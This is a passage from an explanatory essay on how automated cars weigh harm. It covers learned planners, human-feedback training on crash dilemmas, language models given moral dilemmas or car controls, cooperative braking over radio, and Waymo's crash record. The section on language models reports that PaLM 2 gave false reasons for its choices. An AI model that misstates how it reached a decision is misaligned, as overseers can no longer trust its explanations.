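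In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin use this method to train a planner called EthicAR. Its cost function combines average risk, inequality and worst harm, as the Munich planner's does, but leaves out responsibility. The limit applies to the expected total cost over a drive, so low-risk stretches can offset a dangerous moment. The Munich planner instead applies its maximum acceptable risk to each trajectory.

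The learned part of EthicAR chooses a target sideways position and speed for the car, and how long the car should take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional software then computes a smooth path and uses two controllers to follow it, one to correct errors in speed and the other to steer the car back towards the path.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so a program that learns from randomly chosen past experiences is seldom trained on one. Li and Okhrin make EthicAR revisit the experiences whose reward or cost it predicted badly, which include many of the dangerous ones. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 scenes that Waymo, the robotaxi company, recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risks under the strictest cost limit.

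| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with no risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, counting only the car's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| The same, without the extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| The same, without memory of earlier moments | 0.046 | 0.213 |

As in the Munich simulations, most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Li and Okhrin also conclude that protecting others makes the car itself safer. That holds under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest one the selfish version put the car at lower risk (0.025 against 0.031). The results also varied too much between scenes to show whether the conclusion is right.

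In one test scene, a car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard planner and the two reduced versions of EthicAR tried to squeeze past. The full version stayed behind, although nobody had given it a rule about cyclists. In training, however, the software didn't have to forecast the paths of cyclists and pedestrians, as a car on the road must. It calculated risk from the paths they actually followed in the recordings, with some random error added.

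### Learning from what people reward

Engineers can also ask people to compare outcomes, train a second network to predict their preferences, and use its predictions as the reward when training the planner. Chatbot developers use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that applied it to lane changes, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to crash dilemmas.

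Their program takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. They wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that gives the correct answer to each under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is whichever action hits the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer is always to keep course. They also defined a reward for each theory. The utilitarian reward subtracts points for every pedestrian hit, and the Kantian reward subtracts 100 if the car swerves into anybody. Both were off by default, so learned preferences made up 70% of the total reward and basic safety terms made up the rest.

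The preferences came from two people at a college, neither of whom had studied ethics. They looked at pairs of simulated outcomes and picked the one they considered more ethical. The network scores each outcome and predicts the raters' choices from the difference between the two scores, using the same type of formula that Sütfeld and colleagues used for obstacles.

The program gave the codebook's utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios after training on this feedback, and in 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half the scenarios the program chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, because the raters had rewarded apparent heroism. They conclude that a machine trained on human feedback learns the ethics people practise, which differ from those philosophers prescribe.

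The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The research team supplied the codebook and two outsiders supplied the preferences, so the results don't show that anyone prescribes one thing and rewards another. The program never swerved left, although that was the correct choice in half the scenarios. People who admire self-sacrifice or dislike intervening have no obvious reason to prefer swerving right to swerving left. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the program's performance against the codebook kept getting worse, which the team attributes to the network fitting noise in the preferences. The program's behaviour looks more like the result of a training failure than of learning human ethics accurately.

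It is also unclear what counted as self-sacrifice. The codebook counts only pedestrians, so a swerve that kills only the passenger should be a correct utilitarian answer.

### Whether keeping course is Kantian

Mbrice and colleagues treat their Kantian version as a check on the software, since a program that ignores the scenario and always keeps course gets every answer right. They still present the rule as Kant's categorical imperative, which is a doubtful description of it.

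Suppose five people are in front of the car and the next lane is empty. The Kantian reward does not penalize swerving here, because the swerve would hit nobody, but the codebook still requires the car to drive into the five. Hardly anyone could will a universal law that cars run people over when there is room to avoid them. If one person is standing in the next lane, swerving may be wrong, but it does not use that person as a means, just as Thomson's bystander does not use the man on the side track.

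When every swerve would hit somebody who was not in danger before, a better argument for keeping course is that redirecting a threat is wrong, as Hölzer suggests and Thomson came to think. But that argument rests on Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties rather than on Kant's ban on using people, and it covers only some of the 200 scenarios. The rule would be more accurately named "never intervene".

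Other engineers have turned duty into different rules. Gerdes and Thornton treat it as a set of constraints, while Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, associate it with obeying traffic law. A car that follows traffic law would often have to change course, so two programs both described as following duty ethics could do opposite things.

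### What language models choose on paper

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have absorbed many human moral judgements from text. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four of them, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, on written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Most shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often stronger. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When asked why, it often answered that fewer people would die, even when the groups were equal in size.

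Takemoto describes the models as more uncompromising than people. Part of the difference may come from comparing one model with the average of millions of players, since the average can be moderate even if individual players' views are not. A model could match such an average only by answering inconsistently.

Later studies use the same comparison on more models. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 52 models, in which larger models came closer to the human averages. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto tested 75 configurations and measured how far each one's nine effect sizes were from the human ones. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many parameters. Models that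 reason at length before answering also came closer, especially small ones.

Matching the averages more closely does not make a model more ethical. A model that ignored social status would score worse on this measure, even though most players chose to ignore status when they could set a slider for it.

The answers also depend on how researchers present the dilemma. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems under ten ethical framings. In a case involving five lobsters, the models intervened 41% of the time by default, 56% when told to be altruistic and 29% when told to be utilitarian. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models give less weight to the number of lives, and more to self-interest, when a dilemma is presented as an image. This matters for driving because a car's cameras supply images.

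### Language models in control of a car

A model that picks between two written outcomes does not have to recognise the danger, keep up with a moving car or carry out its choice. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested those abilities by letting four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla around traffic cones on a 127-metre course in a car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, after nearly five minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and the other two never passed the first corner.

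The median delay before a driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. The models also failed to follow their own written plans, even when the plans were sensible. After its second attempt, Grok 4.6 correctly concluded that it should send each command before the previous one ran out, but on its third attempt it sent them all too late. Each model had only one series of attempts, so the ranking may change with further testing.

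Giving the model a narrower task helps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SACA*, trained a version of GPT-4o-mini to choose among eight options, including full braking, swerving, a controlled drift and doing nothing. Other software carries out the manoeuvre. In one test with a real car and a simulated truck, the model chose a drift that would make the truck hit the rear of the car, away from the cabin and a nearby pedestrian. The model had 4.2 seconds to answer but took 5.3 to 5.7 on average, and the good results come only from runs in which it answered in time. When no suitable answer is ready, the car falls back on a conventional emergency manoeuvre.

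In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to guide a language model with Confucian ethics. They drew ten principles, such as benevolence and moderation, from 131 classical texts and used them to annotate 135 traffic situations. At each step on a simulated motorway, the model receives the three most similar situations and then speeds up, slows down, changes lane or carries on. In the densest traffic, it completed 72% of runs without a crash, compared with 67% when given the same situations without principles and 44% when ordinary safety rules replaced the Confucian principles.

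The Confucian version also drove more slowly, but caution alone does not explain its advantage, because a model told to drive conservatively completed 55% of its runs. Strangely, safety rules did much worse than no principles at all. The model seems sensitive to the wording of its examples in ways that have little to do with ethics. A 28% crash rate in short runs is also far too high for real roads, and success here means avoiding collisions, which is a poor measure of how the car treats other people.

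Models can avoid collisions by doing little more than slowing down or staying in their lane. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) found that language models mostly drove this way when they had sole control of simulated cars. Waymo gives its language model a supporting role. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), this model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets complicated scenes, while a fast network combines camera, radar and laser data for quick reactions. A third component uses the output of both to produce the driving actions.

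### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues leave the planning to other software and score its proposed paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people affected. Their example comes from a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid lines, while a human driver overtook illegally. They consider a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. Their program rates each person's satisfaction from 0 to 1 at every moment along a path. It averages each person's ratings over time, multiplies the average by that person's weight and adds up the results.

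With equal weights and no oncoming traffic, the best of four paths was the one that overtook the cyclist with the smallest gap. Staying behind came last. The formula for the cyclist helps to explain this surprising result:

satisfaction = e^(−0.2 × metres too close) × e^(−0.2 × seconds followed too long)

Because both constants are 0.2, a car passing one metre too close bothers this imaginary cyclist as much as a car staying behind her for one second too long. Averaging over time then reduces the effect of a brief close pass, whereas the Munich planner keeps the highest risk on each path. The formula contains no estimate of injury. Suryana and colleagues do not endorse the illegal overtaking and say they want to expose such tensions, but much of the tension here comes from the two constants.

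To keep the car from ignoring anyone, they also multiply the total by a balance score that falls to zero if anybody's weight is zero. For a given set of weights, though, this score is the same for every path, so it can flag lopsided weights but cannot make the car choose a fairer path.

### Learned and hand-written planners compared

Engineers can read a hand-written planner's limits and weights, though an obscure setting sometimes matters more than the weights. They can also read EthicAR's cost function, but not the policy it learned, so they have to test how the car behaves. A scoring method like Suryana's could help, because it needs only the paths and can infer the weights that would explain a car's choices.

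Some developers offer written explanations instead. NVIDIA, for example, advertises a driving model whose reasoning developers can inspect. Such explanations may help engineers find faults, but PaLM 2's false reasons show that they may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

In rare situations, a written formula still produces an answer, though possibly a bad one, as long as the car can detect and measure what is around it. A learned planner depends more on its training. Replaying dangerous events more often during training helps the planner learn from them, but it cannot add kinds of events that are missing from the data. Language models have broader knowledge, which is why Waymo uses one for unusual scenes. However, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's head of onboard software as saying that even the best models still hallucinate.

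Learning also makes it harder to tell whose values the car follows. EthicAR's designers chose its reward weights, and they set the same 15-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for leaving the road. The Ethical Decision Head's values depend on two raters, and a language model's depend on its training text and whatever its developer did afterwards. A regulator can ask designers to defend a weight they set, but nobody chose PaLM 2's slight preference for saving fewer people.

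Learned planners are already on the road. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a single model, trained as a whole, now controls Waymo's commercial cars. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes a conventional safety system running alongside a learned driver. This combination seems the most sensible arrangement for now, because engineers can write down and check the most important limits. But as with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, such limits only rule out the worst behaviour, and the learned part still determines which road users get more than the minimum space.

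## Calculations for vehicles that communicate

All the planners described so far choose a path for one car and forecast everyone else's movements. These forecasts are least reliable when several cars react to the same emergency at once, because each car's best action depends on what the others are about to do. A car cannot determine from its own sensors how hard the car behind can brake, or when that car will start braking. Some engineers therefore want cars to share this information by V2X, radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, road equipment or people.

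### Three cars braking in a row

*Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) studies a simple case with three automated cars driving in a line. An obstacle appears in front of the first car, which brakes as hard as it can. The last car does the same once it has the warning. Only the middle car can vary its braking. If it brakes too gently, it hits the first car, and if it brakes too hard, the last car hits it.

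In their main example, the cars are travelling at 20, 18 and 20 m/s, with a gap of 12 metres in front of the middle car and 10 metres behind it. The first and last cars can brake at 6 m/s² and the middle car at 7 m/s². The first car brakes immediately, the middle car after 0.5 seconds and the last car after 0.8 seconds. The safe range for the middle car follows from where each car stops, measured from the middle car's position at the start:

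- The first car starts 12 metres ahead and needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, so it stops at 45.3 metres.
- The last car starts 10 metres behind, covers 16 metres before it brakes and 33.3 metres while braking, so it stops at 39.3 metres.
- The middle car covers 9 metres before it brakes and 18² / 2a metres while braking at a rate of a, so it stops at 9 + 162/a metres.

The middle car must stop between 39.3 and 45.3 metres, which means braking at between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s². If it brakes at its full 7 m/s², the last car hits it from behind at a relative speed of about 5.7 m/s (21 km/h). Braking as hard as possible, which Hölzer's default might seem to require, therefore causes a crash that gentler braking avoids.

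Small changes to the last car would remove the safe range. If it started braking 0.3 seconds later, or could brake at only 5 m/s², the middle car would hit at least one of its neighbours however hard it braked. Radar can measure the last car's speed and distance, but not its reaction time or the state of its brakes.

Sidorenko and colleagues conclude that automated cars must cooperate to resolve such dilemmas, and their subtitle calls cooperation "the Only Ethical Path to Multi-Vehicle Safety". The example does not support so strong a claim. Communication gives a car better information about the car behind, but a car without a radio could assume typical brakes and a typical delay for that car. If those assumptions had led it to brake at 5 m/s², it would have prevented this crash.

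### When every braking rate causes a crash

If there is no safe range, the middle car looks for the braking rate that does the least harm. The harm to car 1 in a collision with car 2 is

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × Δv

where m₁ and m₂ are the cars' masses and Δv is the difference in their speeds just before impact. This is the Munich planner's change in speed for two vehicles moving in the same direction, without the second formula that turns it into a probability of serious injury.

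The program tries every braking rate from zero to the middle car's maximum. For each one, it finds the first collision and calculates the harm. It then works out the cars' new speeds from their momentum and how much they bounce apart, and checks whether a second collision follows. Finally, it multiplies each car's harm by a weight for that car's "importance" and adds up the results.

In a second example, the gaps are only 5 and 7 metres:

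| Middle car's braking rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 4.14 m/s² | It hits the first car |
| 4.14 to 5.01 m/s² | It hits the first car, then the last car hits it |
| 5.01 to 6.62 m/s² | The last car hits it, then it hits the first car |
| Above 6.62 m/s² | The last car hits it |

The middle car crashes whatever it does. The people in the first car escape only if the middle car brakes harder than 6.62 m/s², and those in the last car only if it brakes more gently than 4.14 m/s². The choice depends partly on the weights, and Sidorenko and colleagues leave the ethics of setting them to others.

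The calculation is not neutral even when all vehicles have equal weights, because the harms to two colliding vehicles then add up to the difference in their speeds, whatever their masses. A program that minimises the total therefore treats a small car hit by a lorry the same as one hit by another small car at the same difference in speed. In an interview for Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars*, Sidorenko describes cars with different numbers of passengers cooperating to save the most people. But the formula counts vehicles rather than people, so the number of passengers could affect the result only through the weights.

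The model assumes that nobody steers, the cars don't spin, each car keeps a constant speed until it brakes, and each pair collides at most once. It also assumes that the middle car has exact data on its neighbours' speeds, distances, masses and brakes. Perhaps the largest simplification is that only one car adjusts its braking. In a line of four, the second and third cars would both be middle cars, and the best braking rate for each would depend on the other's.

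Later work relaxes only some of these assumptions. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a middle car that can vary its braking from moment to moment. It also measures the severity of a crash by the square of the difference in speed, so one crash at 10 m/s counts as twice as bad as two at 5 m/s, whereas the earlier formula rates them equally. The learned method avoided some crashes that constant braking could not, and combining it with the 2023 calculation made it more reliable. There are still only three cars in a line, and the last one still brakes as hard as it can.

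Other engineers use shared information in more varied traffic, mainly to avoid collisions rather than to distribute harm. In simulation, the cooperative planner *CoSel* (2026) had collisions on 32 of 85 routes, compared with 52 to 64 for four other systems.

### When the warning does not arrive

Radio messages sometimes get lost, and a plan that depends on them can then do more damage than having no plan. *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024) compares two ways for the three cars to respond when the first car sends repeated warnings. In normal braking, each following car brakes fully as soon as a warning reaches it. In cooperative braking, both following cars wait to brake until times they agreed on beforehand, and the middle car then brakes at a gentler, calculated rate.

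Cooperative braking can fail in two ways. If the warning reaches the last car late, the middle car brakes as planned, but the last car starts too late for the plan to work. If the warning reaches the middle car late, the last car waits for its agreed moment when it could already have been braking. A 2023 paper estimated that with warnings sent every 100 milliseconds, waits of about 140 milliseconds for the middle car and 160 for the last car would keep the chance of failure to 1%.

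They therefore propose a rule that cooperation must not raise risk above the level of normal braking. Risk here means average harm over all the ways in which messages might arrive or get lost. They simulated three cases:

- In the first, normal braking already avoids a crash more than 80% of the time. Cooperation raises this to 100% if the middle car brakes at between 3.9 and 6.8 m/s².
- In the second, the best cooperative plan cuts risk from 2.66 to 0.18 and raises the chance of no crash from 15% to 94%.
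- In the third, the best plan lowers risk but makes a crash certain, whereas normal braking has a 1.8% chance of avoiding one. The plan keeps total harm to 2 or less 88.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for normal braking.

The three cars have equal weights, so a total harm of 2 means the speed differences in all the collisions add up to 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. Most people would probably give up a 1.8% chance of avoiding a crash for a good chance of having only a minor one. A rule that maximised the chance of avoiding a crash would make the opposite choice.

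In the second case, the agreed braking time was the earliest moment a warning could arrive, so the whole improvement came from the middle car braking less hard. The comparison may overstate the benefit of cooperation, because the simulated cars wait for a radio message before braking, while a real car would also detect the car ahead slowing down.

The rule has a gap because it compares only total risk. A plan could satisfy it by making the last car much safer and the first car slightly less safe, even though the people in the first car might never have agreed to this. A stricter rule would forbid any plan that raises the risk to anyone in the group, but it would also rule out some plans that prevent a lot of harm.

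According to Sidorenko's doctoral thesis, *Cooperative Automated Driving for Enhanced Safety and Ethical Decision-Making*, cars that warn each other by radio can drive closer together than cars with only their own sensors, at the same level of safety. Shorter gaps save fuel and road space, which makes it tempting to use the safety benefit of communication this way, but they leave less room if the warning fails.

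### When a message is wrong

*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of communication failure. Information can be old, but its time stamp lets a car detect its age and drive more cautiously. Wrong information can appear current, so the car trusts it. Information can also be missing because another vehicle has no radio.

To check that faulty messages caused a crash, Wu and colleagues run each scenario twice, once with those messages and once with correct information. They count the failure only if the car crashes in the first run and stays safe in the second.

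A car can send wrong information even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose that, in the example with gaps of 12 and 10 metres, the last car reports that it can brake at 8 m/s², as it could when new, but it can now reach only 6 m/s². The middle car calculates that it can safely brake at any rate from 4.46 m/s² to its maximum of 7 m/s². If it chooses the midpoint of that range, the last car hits it at a relative speed of about 11 km/h.

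Owners may also have a reason to lie about their brakes. If the last car reports brakes of only 5.3 m/s², the middle car's safe braking range shrinks to between 4.46 and 4.66 m/s². If it brakes at the midpoint, it stops 0.8 metres behind the first car instead of 3.3. The last car gains about 2.5 metres of room, taken from the gap between the two cars in front.

The importance weights are even more open to abuse, because Sidorenko and colleagues would have cars broadcast them along with their masses and braking capabilities. With gaps of 5 and 7 metres, the last car could claim to be very important and make the middle car brake at less than 4.14 m/s² and hit the first car instead. A digital signature can show which car sent a message, but not whether the message is true. Cars can check a neighbour's speed and distance with their own sensors, and regulators could certify masses and brakes.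 No sensor can check importance, which is a good reason not to let cars set their own weights.

### Owners who want different things

Communication also does not help if the cars' owners disagree about whom to protect. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes driving experiments in which a person and an automated car each had instructions to drive either considerately or as if in a rush. When both behaved selfishly, they crashed. A survey, *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), describes cars that share "cost landscapes" by radio so that nearby cars brake or change lanes at similar thresholds, but somebody must decide which costs they share.

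*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that lets the passenger choose how much weight the car gives to the passenger's life and to another person's. The control has either three modes (altruistic, impartial and egoistic) or a continuous scale on which the two weights add up to 1. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the action with the lower result.

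Suppose the passenger sets her own weight at 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 70%, staying on course scores 0.28 and the car does not swerve, although an impartial car would. With a weight of 0.95, the car would kill the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this should be legal and leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be. In a follow-up, *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (2020), Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues explored a car that learns its own setting as a compromise between its passengers' preferences and social values.

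Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Pan (2022) presents their example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their article. One car holds two people and the other holds one, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three places. The cars meet in a situation where everyone in one car must die. One person dies if both cars minimise deaths, but an average of 1.5 people die if both protect their own passengers.

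The table extends the example to Johanna, one of the three, and gives her chance of dying once the dilemma occurs, assuming each car is equally likely to be the one that decides.

| Johanna's setting | Others minimise deaths | Others protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protect passengers | 17% | 50% |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. The same is true for the other two, so all three choose it and face a 50% chance of death instead of 33%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

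Insurance might solve the problem without a mandate. Contissa and colleagues expect selfish settings to cost more to insure, and a large enough surcharge would remove Johanna's reason to choose one, at least if she is not rich. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people may also be less selfish than the argument assumes, at least when they choose between risks instead of certain deaths.

A mandate could also lead to more deaths by putting buyers off, as Bonnefon and colleagues warned. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 74% said they were likely to buy a driverless car when no setting was mentioned, but only 47% if every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, the figures were 82% when no setting was mentioned and 60% if every car had to protect pedestrians.

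As a rough calculation, suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, driverless cars cause 90% fewer deaths than the cars they replace, and people buy the cars they said they would. If 74% of cars are driverless, 334 people die a year. If 47% are, 577 die. Only 47 of those 577 deaths involve driverless cars, so even a perfect crash setting could not make up the difference of 243 deaths.

However, the survey did not ask how likely people were to buy a car whose setting they could choose. Willingness may have fallen partly because the later questions made people think about fatal crashes. As one possible compromise, Takaguchi and colleagues suggest allowing personal settings at first and introducing a mandate once most human-driven cars are gone.

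Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both options. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, while a mandatory one takes the decision away from individuals and sacrifices whoever is outnumbered. He compares the mandatory setting to John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed for their organs. The lottery would save lives, but people would live in fear of it. Bracanović therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another, even though he accepts that a mandatory setting would save more people.

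The comparison with the lottery is a stronger objection to swerving into a bystander than to Gogoll and Müller's example, because the lottery kills people who were in no danger, whereas everyone in the two cars is already in danger. It is also unclear what having no setting would mean for the middle car in a line of three, since it has to brake at some rate. Always braking fully may be a defensible rule, but it still determines who gets hurt, because the last car's passengers will tend to suffer the crash.

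### One rule for a whole fleet

The prisoner's dilemma changes when one company runs all the cars. Its setting then applies to both cars in Johanna's example, so the company can lower its passengers' risk from 50% to 33% by minimising deaths. The company has less reason to be fair to pedestrians, because they are not paying for the ride.

A company that installs one rule in thousands of cars is setting a policy, so judging each crash separately misses much of what it has chosen. A human driver who stays on course and kills several people, when swerving would have killed one, can say that he let people die but did not actively kill anyone. Contissa and colleagues show that someone who decides in advance that a car will stay on course cannot rely on this distinction, because she chose that instruction over an instruction to swerve.

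Other people also adapt to a policy. In the example with gaps of 12 and 10 metres, the last car would need about 17 metres to stop safely if the middle car braked fully, so it is following too closely. The middle car makes up for this by braking more gently and stopping nearer the first car. This is sensible in a single case because it prevents a crash, but as a rule that everyone knows about, it makes tailgating safer for the tailgater and transfers some of the danger to the people in front. A designer could give the last car a lower weight when it follows too closely, as the responsibility principle suggests, but its passengers would then be at greater risk because of how the car drives.

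If a software update contains a rule that overestimates or underestimates how hard the car behind can brake, every car in the fleet has that error until the company corrects it, whereas one human driver's misjudgment does not cause other drivers to make the same mistake at the same moment.

Some effects of a policy appear only when many crashes are counted together. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies' cars both prevent 80% of road deaths. With one company's cars, the remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians, while with the other's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. If each company's cars replaced driving that used to kill 1,000 people a year, 200 a year would still die in each case. The first company's cars would kill 100 pedestrians and the second's 180, though an investigator could examine any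 one of those crashes and find nothing unfair.

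## The record of driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars have now driven far enough for researchers to measure how often their crashes injure people. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because its American rivals have run fewer cars and published little about their mileage. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

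### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Many of these crashes are so minor that human drivers wouldn't report them to the police, so Waymo's main comparison with human drivers covers only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because dense districts have higher crash rates, it weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. For crashes with any injury, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which NHTSA puts at 32% of all injury crashes.

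Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash in 200 miles.

Correcting the benchmark for unreported crashes raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes only from 74% to 82%. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected under the corrected benchmark and about 696 under the uncorrected one.

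The figure for serious crashes rests on very few events. Waymo's rates imply about three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark for both cities. With a count of three, the true average could plausibly be between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be between 85% and 99%. The count could also be too low, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms that it was, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

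*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the same basic method to the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, *New Study*, the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 85% fewer serious crashes, though the figure for serious crashes is again based on a small number of events.

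### Objections and replies

In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper reported the doubts of several independent researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen any unbiased and transparent analysis and that outsiders lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

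Six months later, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, published their own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. They read the federal crash reports up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injury. This answers much of Liu's objection, although the mileage and the crash descriptions still came from Waymo.

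Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Much of the difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, while Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Teoh's comparison and 90% fewer in Waymo's.

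The independent study includes too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to confirm the results for these groups. It found one crash with a pedestrian, where human rates would predict about four, and three with cyclists, against an expected two or three. The evidence that pedestrians and cyclists are safer around driverless cars therefore comes mainly from Waymo's larger counts.

Liu also pointed out that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The benchmark excludes freeways but includes fast surface roads. In Teoh's data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by district reduces this mismatch but probably does not remove it, because one district can contain both fast and slow roads.

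Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect using crashes above a severity threshold from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. When the driverless car had somebody inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good reply because it shows that the cars have fewer violent crashes as well as fewer people inside.

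Koopman and Liu also doubt that miles driven on old software are evidence about new software. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update, while Waymo says that dividing the mileage leaves too few crashes to compare. The earlier totals in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) allow a rough check. From the end of March to the end of June 2026, the cars had about 28 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 160, again a reduction of a little over 80%.

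Deaths are harder to compare. In the first 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes but were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that this is a higher rate per mile than the national average of about one death every 80 million miles. But the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's figure includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. If a fatal crash involves 1.5 vehicles and one death on average, the average vehicle is in a fatal crash about every 53 million miles, compared with 64 million for Waymo. Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

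Safer robotaxis might also fail to reduce total deaths if they lead people to travel more by car. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cancel the benefit, but this calculation seems wrong. With an 82% lower crash rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But a ride that replaces a bus journey removes almost no human driving, so it adds some crash risk no matter how safe the car is.

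### Who still gets hurt

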